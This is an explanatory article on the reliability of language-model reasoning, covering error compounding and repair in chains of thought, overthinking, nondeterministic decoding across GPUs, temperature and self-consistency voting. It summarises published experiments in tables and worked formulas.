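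The most useful comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. With identical prompts, the reasoning version's answers were steadier on all three tests:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Reasoning version, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, spread | Reasoning version, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.9% | 65.4% | 0.375 | 0.147 |
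| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 35.1% | 40.2% | 0.347 | 0.303 |
| GPQA | 28.1% | 30.0% | 0.470 | 0.404 |

On MATH, much of the gain probably reflects higher accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy hardly changed, but the spread still fell by 14%. Both versions wrote out their reasoning, so the use of chain-of-thought can't explain the difference. Longer chains might explain it, but so might anything else that changed when DeepSeek retrained the model.

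## What happens when a reasoning chain contains an error or runs too long?

A model can read a question correctly and still make a mistake partway through its chain of thought. A longer chain gives the model more chances to make errors, but also more chances to find and fix them.

### Compounding errors and repair

In the simplest model of this problem, each of $n$ steps is wrong with probability $e$, whatever came before, and the model never repairs an error. The chance that the whole chain is right is then

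$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.01$, this is 37% for $n=100$ and 0.004% for $n=1{,}000$. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who used it in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

The same formula also gives reason for optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the number is $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-e)$, which is about 69 steps at a per-step error rate of 1% and about 693 at 0.1%. A small improvement in single-step accuracy can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

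The assumption that matters most is that the model never repairs anything. Suppose instead that a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$ at each later step. The chance of being on track after $n$ steps is then

$$p_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Chance of repair per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
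| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Accuracy no longer falls towards zero. It settles at $r/(e+r)$, so length does little harm even when the chance of repair is modest. But this requires the model to be able to go back and fix old errors. If it fixes 90% of errors immediately and can never fix the rest, accuracy is $(1-0.1e)^n$, which is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Some errors can't be fixed in practice, for example when an agent has already deleted the wrong file.

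Arbuzov and colleagues dispute a different assumption, that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, perhaps 9% of a text, depend on distant context and account for most of the risk of error. Concentrating the risk in these tokens doesn't by itself make the text much more reliable. If 9 tokens out of 100 each have an 11% chance of being wrong and the others are safe, the text has no errors with probability $0.89^9$, or 35%, about the same as before. Their conclusion depends on their hypothesis that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If the share stayed at 9% at every length, the probability of an error-free text would still fall exponentially with length.

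### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

The simple model can also be too optimistic, because a language model may make more mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the language model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

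Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, though, even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so the drop was not just earlier errors carried forward.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. Earlier mistakes did not affect the accuracy of thinking models.

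*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. The error rate at step $t$ is $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the error rate when all earlier steps are correct and $c$ is the influence of earlier errors. With $\bar q=0.01$ and $c=0.02$, the rate climbs from 1% at the first step to 7% at the hundredth. The chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is still 37%, because the effect only begins after a first error, but a chain that has gone wrong becomes harder to correct. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

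Chain-of-thought also made much longer runs possible. When the models had to process many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 without a chain failed at four words, while its reasoning version, R1, handled more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If the error rate were constant and errors were never corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 3,000 steps.

### Errors inserted into a partial solution

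Researchers can estimate the chance of repair by putting an error into a solution and letting the model finish it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, did this with 13 models and the GSM8K school mathematics problems, using 100 problems for each of five changes:

- False arithmetic gives one equation a wrong result.
- Changed units turn, say, minutes into seconds, with the conversion done correctly.
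- A false opinion adds that the author of the problem believes a wrong equation, and leaves the right one in place.
- Skipped steps cut the solution short and ask for the answer at once.
- Extra steps add irrelevant remarks to a correct solution.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an undamaged partial solution:

| Model | False arithmetic | Changed units | False opinion | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
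|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Large models recover from false arithmetic more often than small ones. In one problem, the partial solution stated that 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, when the right answer was 28. Gemini 3 Flash met a similar error in another problem, called it a typo and recalculated. Judging roughly by the share of accuracy each model kept, Ministral 3B recovered from about 28% of the errors and GPT-5.2 from about 93%.

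Changing the units lowered the accuracy of all thirteen models, but the losses are harder to interpret. Several large models lost only 1 to 3 points, which could be chance with 100 problems. The grading also inflates the losses. One question asked for a time in minutes, and GPT-4o mini gave 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes, which is the right duration in the wrong unit. Other questions asked only how long something would take, so an answer in seconds is arguably right.

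Extra steps had little effect, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the correct solution was still in the text. In the paper's example, the padded text includes the final answer. The false opinion sometimes did harm in a less obvious way. Ministral 8B ignored a claim that 40 + 5 = 4, but then reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase of five squats itself grew by five each day, and answered 60 instead of 45.

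All these solutions were short, between 3 and 10 steps, and were written by people. A model asked to complete someone else's work may reasonably rely on it more than on its own.

### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, avoided this problem by changing chains that the models had written themselves. They took nine reasoning models with downloadable weights and kept only the problems that all nine had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, changed it there, and had the same model continue it eight times.

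They tested seven changes to the reasoning chain. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct next step written by a different model, and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far. Two added noise, one by scattering random characters through the last step and the other by replacing that step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were meant to mislead: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought about another topic.

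These are the shares of continuations that still reached the right answer in mathematics after a change at the 10% point:

| Change | Nemotron 8B | R1-Llama 8B | QwQ 32B | EXAONE 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 99.3% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Paraphrase | 80.4% | 77.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Random characters | 87.7% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 97.1% | 93.3% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
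| Wrong step | 99.1% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Invented fact | 99.1% | 94.5% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Unrelated chain | 84.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 48.7% |

The first row is a control, because it contains no false statements. A wrong step did hardly more damage than a correct one, with a difference of 1.6 points for R1-Llama 8B and less for the other three models. Even the smallest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered from a wrong step 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% after a correct one. Changing the subject often did more damage than inserting an error. EXAONE followed the unrelated chain so readily that it failed on more than half of the problems.

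Early changes usually did more harm than late ones, probably because a chain that is 90% complete already contains most of the solution. For R1-Llama 8B, recovery from a wrong step rose from 91.7% at the 10% point to 99.0% at the 90% point. QwQ's recovery from the Wikipedia paragraph instead fell from 84.7% to 76.5%.

Repeated errors did not add up as the simple model predicts. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, and R1-Llama 8B's fell from 95.0% to 88.1%. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 52.0% with the second wrong step, but the next three together lowered it by only another 6.4 points. The problems it still solved after the second wrong step were probably the easiest ones for it.

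These recovery rates are probably higher than they would be on hard problems. Every model could solve every problem here, so it could always work out the right step again. On a problem near the limit of its ability, a model may not be able to tell which of two steps is wrong.

### Expressions of doubt

After most of the changes, the models wrote sentences such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". The researchers had another language model label the 20 sentences after each change. In unchanged chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences.

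Paraphrasing instead lowered the share, to 6.8% in the rewritten part and to 7.6% in what the model wrote next. The paraphrases removed the hesitant phrases, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains afterwards, typically by 35% to 60%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery and that models are sensitive to the style of their own reasoning.

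The evidence for the second claim is good, at least for smaller models. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the sampled mathematics paraphrases to be equivalent to the originals, so faulty paraphrases can't easily explain losses of around 20%. But QwQ and EXAONE lost almost nothing.

The claim about doubt is less certain. Chains that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't. The researchers tested doubt directly on the logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after each change. At the 10% point, this raised recovery from an unrelated chain by 20.5 points, so prompted doubt seems to help a model return to the subject. Recovery from a wrong step rose by only 0.9 points, but most models were already recovering from those. Recovery from a paraphrase rose by 3.0 points, which undid only a little of the harm from paraphrasing.

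General ability mattered more. When QwQ took over a damaged chain, it solved at least 97% of the logic problems, even if the smallest model had written the beginning. When the smallest model took over from QwQ, it solved 67%. Models have also become better at finding errors when asked. On a test of locating the first mistake in a chain of arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 44% and o3 91%.

Recovery takes extra tokens. A wrong step made the median model's chain 16% longer, and an inserted Wikipedia paragraph made it 158% longer. The paper's averages are much higher, at 41% to 68% for a wrong step, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after almost any change, including a harmless one.

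### Faulty worked examples

An error can also appear in the worked examples that a user puts before a question. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* They left the questions and answers in three examples unchanged and added statements to the reasoning between them. Some were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the oceans, and others were relevant but wrong, such as 5 + 9 = 14 in a base-9 sum.

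On base-9 addition, GPT-3.5 solved 46.4% of problems with clean examples:

| Added statements per example | Irrelevant | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 26.6% | 6.0% |

The damage was smaller on other tasks. With the most heavily corrupted examples, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 28.3% on family relationships and from 32.7% to 22.7% on translating commands into action sequences. The model recovered much of the lost accuracy when it was given one clean example to compare with the faulty ones, so that it could rewrite them before answering.

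Faulty examples probably do more harm than a single faulty step because the model learns a method from them. A model that copies examples with base-10 sums in base-9 addition will repeat the error in every problem. The risk should be greatest for unfamiliar tasks, since a model that already knows how to add in base 9 barely needs the examples.

### When a model rejects a correct solution

A model's tendency to doubt its own steps can lead it to discard correct steps as well as wrong ones. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three reasoning models problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They inserted the complete correct solution at various points in each chain, introduced by "Alternatively," as if the model had just thought of it.

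The models often kept reasoning for thousands of tokens, questioned the solution and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. On one problem, none of the models reached the right answer with any confidence. One settled on it nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution appeared, citing lack of time as a reason.

This small preliminary study doesn't report how often the models rejected the solution. It also doesn't test what they do with a wrong solution inserted in the same way. A model that accepted every solution would look perfect in this experiment but fail badly when the inserted solution was wrong. The important test is whether a model accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones.

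### Tasks where longer reasoning gives worse answers

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it is useful. It always wastes tokens, and on some tasks it also seems to lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks where accuracy drops. In one, where the answer is always 2, the prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have.

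They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for a specific amount. In the natural version, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right on the fruit questions, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning in both versions. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable. In the reasoning chains, models identified the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details.

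Familiar wording could also mislead models. One prompt described the birthday paradox, in which people in a room share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. The models tried to solve the paradox, although the answer was 1.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but when Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it a few examples with real grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, most models became less accurate as their reasoning got longer in the natural version, but results in the controlled version were mixed.

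These results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not that it usually does. The same models stayed highly accurate with long reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results whether the newest models still fail on the tasks where longer reasoning reduced accuracy.

### Does length cause the errors?

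Wrong answers tend to come with longer chains. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier work in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens. But models write more and fail more often on hard questions, so this pattern would appear even if extra reasoning did no harm.

In their natural version, Gema and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. But a model that gets confused early may write more because it is confused. This could explain R1's fall from 70% to 30%, which disappeared when the researchers set the length. Claude Opus 4's decline on the fruit questions is better evidence that length itself does harm, because it appeared in both versions.

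Researchers also measure accuracy at successive points in a chain by making the model answer immediately. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, scored 41.4% on the GPQA Diamond science questions with 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. At the largest budget, almost three answers changed from right to wrong for each one that changed from wrong to right. But the test has only 198 questions, so the final decline is about five answers.

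Some curves of this kind count only the chains still running, so measured accuracy can fall even when no answer changes. Suppose four chains are running and three of them have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75% to 50%.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two effects. Let $M(T)$ be the accuracy at $T$ tokens of the chains still running then. The change between $T$ and a later point $T'$ is the sum of two parts:

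- the change in accuracy, from $T$ to $T'$, of the chains that last until $T'$;
- the accuracy at $T$ of the chains that last until $T'$, minus the accuracy at $T$ of all the chains running then.

Only the first part measures what extra reasoning does to answers. In the example it is zero, and the second part is −25 points. They applied this to the MATH-500 problems between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens:

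| Model | Change in the curve | From changed answers | From chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Wherever the curve fell, the chains still running were in fact improving. Qwen3.5, the one model from 2026, had no decline to explain.

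Extra reasoning sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers found 379 points where the 1.5B model already had a correct answer and continued from each point four times. Accuracy could only fall because every case started from a correct answer, and it fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

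A perfect stopping rule, which knows the correct answer and stops each chain at its best point, therefore raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model, while using 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical rules tested improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Both models are small and were tested on mathematics problems, so these results don't rule out larger losses on tasks like the fruit questions.

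*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger numbers. Across six models, 41% to 74% of the reasoning came after the point of highest measured accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points lower than at that point. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If true accuracy stayed at 50% and researchers measured it at ten points with 100 trials each, the highest measurement would be about 8 points too high on average. The paper also finds that most later steps don't change accuracy, which suggests that overthinking wastes tokens more often than it makes answers wrong.

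Stopping early can cause a wrong answer. At 90 of the points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction that replaced it with a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

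## Does a model give the same answer twice, and does voting help?

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even with the same model and settings, although it involves no random choice. Sampling varies between runs by design, and self-consistency uses this variation by taking a vote over several samples.

### Why greedy decoding can give different answers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains this with a format that keeps only three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds up to 1,010.

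A model's outputs can vary because the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies with how many other people are using the server at that moment. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, works on them in parallel and combines the results, and the software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. Another common explanation is that the parts finish in a random order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

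These rounding differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same question that diverge at one word. "Know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the other. The model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

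Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different context. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", which is also correct. Later differences produced the other versions.

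In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's outputs on an idle server and a busy one. Many outputs matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost no matching stretches after the first difference. This result overstates the change in meaning because they compared the outputs position by position. One extra word shifts all the later ones, so even an identical sentence after it counts as different.

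Longer outputs have more chances to diverge. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compare the gap $g$ between the two highest logits with the amount $\Delta$ by which that gap changes on a different type of GPU. The top two tokens swap places if the change is larger than the gap and goes in the right direction, which it does half the time. The chance of a swap at one token, and the chance that two outputs of $L$ tokens differ somewhere, are then

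$$p=\tfrac12\,P(g<|\Delta|),\qquad 1-(1-p)^L.$$

In their data, about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, which means that the top token was at most 1.1 times as probable as the next. The typical change was 0.063 with 16-bit arithmetic and 0.000018 with 32-bit arithmetic. If the share of tokens with a gap below a small number $x$ is about $0.1x$, these values give a rough estimate of how often outputs diverge:

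| Output length | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 27% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | nearly 100% | 0.9% |

The formula assumes that gaps and changes are independent. Cooper and colleagues found that its predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rate. Still, a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens in 16-bit arithmetic will almost certainly write a different chain of thought on different hardware.

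### How much do the answers change?

A different chain doesn't have to lead to a different answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points:

| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, 16-bit | MATH-500, 32-bit |
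|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what we would get if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right, although twelve scores give only a rough estimate. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, more than 90% of R1-Qwen 7B's outputs diverged between setups, but the number of correct answers varied by only about five. Some changes from right to wrong were probably canceled out by changes from wrong to right, but most divergences must not have affected whether the answer was right.

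Differences can also be cosmetic in larger models. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote six different versions in 50 runs of one programming prompt at temperature 0. The versions differed in things like variable names and spacing.

An agent's runs can diverge more, because an early difference can change which files it opens and which tools it uses. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. At temperature 0, one agent based on Qwen3 32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Someone who ran the agent once before a change and once after could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

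Some variation that looks random comes from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of outputs differed between GPUs for this reason alone, so they held the date constant.

### Making runs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical. The new programs were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short outputs with Qwen3 8B. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, has since built on this method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

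The slowdown can affect users who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together on SGLang. Only one had to be repeatable, but the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, LLM-42 goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. But *CoRun* (2026) found LLM-42 slower than the rewritten GPU programs when every request had to be repeatable.

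None of this guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU. For that, Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic, which takes about twice the memory and time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged.

LayerCast makes swaps rare but doesn't keep the order of additions constant. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse keeps it constant for the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. Across three types of GPU, between 31% and 100% of problems gave different outputs with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the model and test. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%, and ReproFuse to a single problem on one test. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the rest of the server software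 also matters, because it can give even perfectly repeatable programs different inputs.

Repeatable output helps auditors reproduce decisions and programmers find bugs, but it doesn't make the answer more reliable. If two answers are nearly tied, fixed arithmetic makes the model pick the same one every time, but a typo in the question can still change its choice.

### What temperature does

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, so the case for using it depends partly on accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics at temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures gave better accuracy but more variation between runs. Changing only the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points.

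At a fixed temperature of 0.8, scores varied by 5 to 15 points depending on the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of only about 9 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges between the lowest and highest scores. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which cuts the standard deviation to about a third of that for a single run.

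Greedy decoding can make a reasoning model less accurate by causing it to repeat itself in a loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 32B with its weights compressed to 2 bits. Raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of outputs with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%. The same compression badly damaged the smaller Qwen3 8B, which scored about 16% at either temperature.

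Temperature affects some models more than others. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0, the value its developers suggest, and 20.4% at 0. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% at its suggested 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers, its average error barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, according to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026).

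Higher temperatures make a single run less representative. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, and compared single runs with the overall result of five. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Both figures are slightly too high, because each single run is one of the five.

DeepSeek's service accepts a temperature setting for its R1 model but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that when R1 was sent the same prompt twice with the temperature set to 0, its two chains of thought differed in length by about 13%.

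*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that users who draw several samples often need only a single temperature, provided they tune it for the number of samples. If they draw ten samples and each has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer is 65%. A temperature that doubled the chance per sample would raise this to 89%. For a question with a 0.1% chance per sample, the same doubling would raise the chance of at least one right answer only from 1% to 2%. Very easy questions also benefit little, so the choice of temperature depends mainly on questions of medium difficulty.

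Variation between runs is useful if someone can recognize a right answer. DeepSWE, running in a different agent program, solved 34.4% of the coding problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A programmer can run tests to find the attempt that works. Most questions have no such tests, so choosing an answer takes either a trained scorer or a vote.

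### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting over chains of thought. The method has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to write a chain of thought.
2. Sample several chains, for example 40 at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

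One of the paper's questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, through different steps.

Voting works because many chains can lead to the same answer. The probability of an answer $a$ is the sum over all chains $c$:

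$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,c)$$

If the most probable chain has a probability of 0.20 and leads to a wrong answer, while three others have 0.15 each and lead to the right one, the right answer has a total of 0.45. Greedy decoding follows only one chain, but a vote estimates the totals. (Voting is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which two outputs match if their final answers do.)

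With 40 samples, voting improved PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, on every test. These are some of the accuracies:

| Test | Greedy decoding | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| Multi-step general knowledge (StrategyQA) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 85.2% | 88.7% |

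Forty samples cost about forty times as much as one, but Wang and colleagues found that five or ten give most of the benefit.

Voting works poorly with beam search because the texts in a beam tend to be too alike. On AQuA, UL2, a smaller model, scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 16.1% with a beam of width 10. A vote among the ten beams raised this to 21.2%, while a vote among ten random samples reached 25.3%. Single samples averaged 19.7%, so sampling beat greedy decoding only when combined with voting.

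Reasoning models also gain from voting, though a model that already solves nearly every problem can gain little. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, solved 71.0% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 86.7% with a vote over 64 attempts.

### When does a majority get it right?

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five samples is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three are:

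$$P_5=10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

With $p=0.6$, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With $p=0.4$, it is right only 32% of the time. With 41 samples, the figures are about 90% and 10%, so voting makes the model's more likely result, right or wrong, even more likely.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are all different. With enough samples, the right answer wins. But if 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

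The guide also claims that accuracy always rises with the number of samples. This is wrong when some questions mislead the model systematically. The table shows three sets of two-answer questions on which a single sample is right 60% of the time on average:

| Chance of a right answer | One sample | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.8 on half the questions, 0.4 on the others | 60% | 63% | 50% |
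| 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on the others | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle row, a few votes help, but a large number gives worse results than a single sample. The votes on each question are independent in all three rows, but they come from one model and share its errors. This weakens the gain from voting, because most of the votes are wrong on some questions.

The last row also shows that agreement doesn't prove an answer is correct, since all the votes there are unanimous and 40% of them are wrong. Wang and colleagues found that answers with more agreement were more often right, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially when something in the question leads the model to the same mistake every time.

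Voting doesn't remove all variation between runs either. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) repeated a five-sample vote five times on 181 difficult questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a small reasoning model, gave exactly the right answer to 18.8% of them in one run and 26.5% in another. We would expect this on hard questions, where the leading answers can be about equally likely. If two answers are equally likely, a vote of any odd size will pick each one half the time.

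### Giving confident answers more weight

A simple vote counts every answer equally, regardless of confidence. If three chains give one answer with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two give another with 0.9 each, the first answer wins the simple vote by 3 to 2 but loses a vote weighted by confidence, 1.5 to 1.8.

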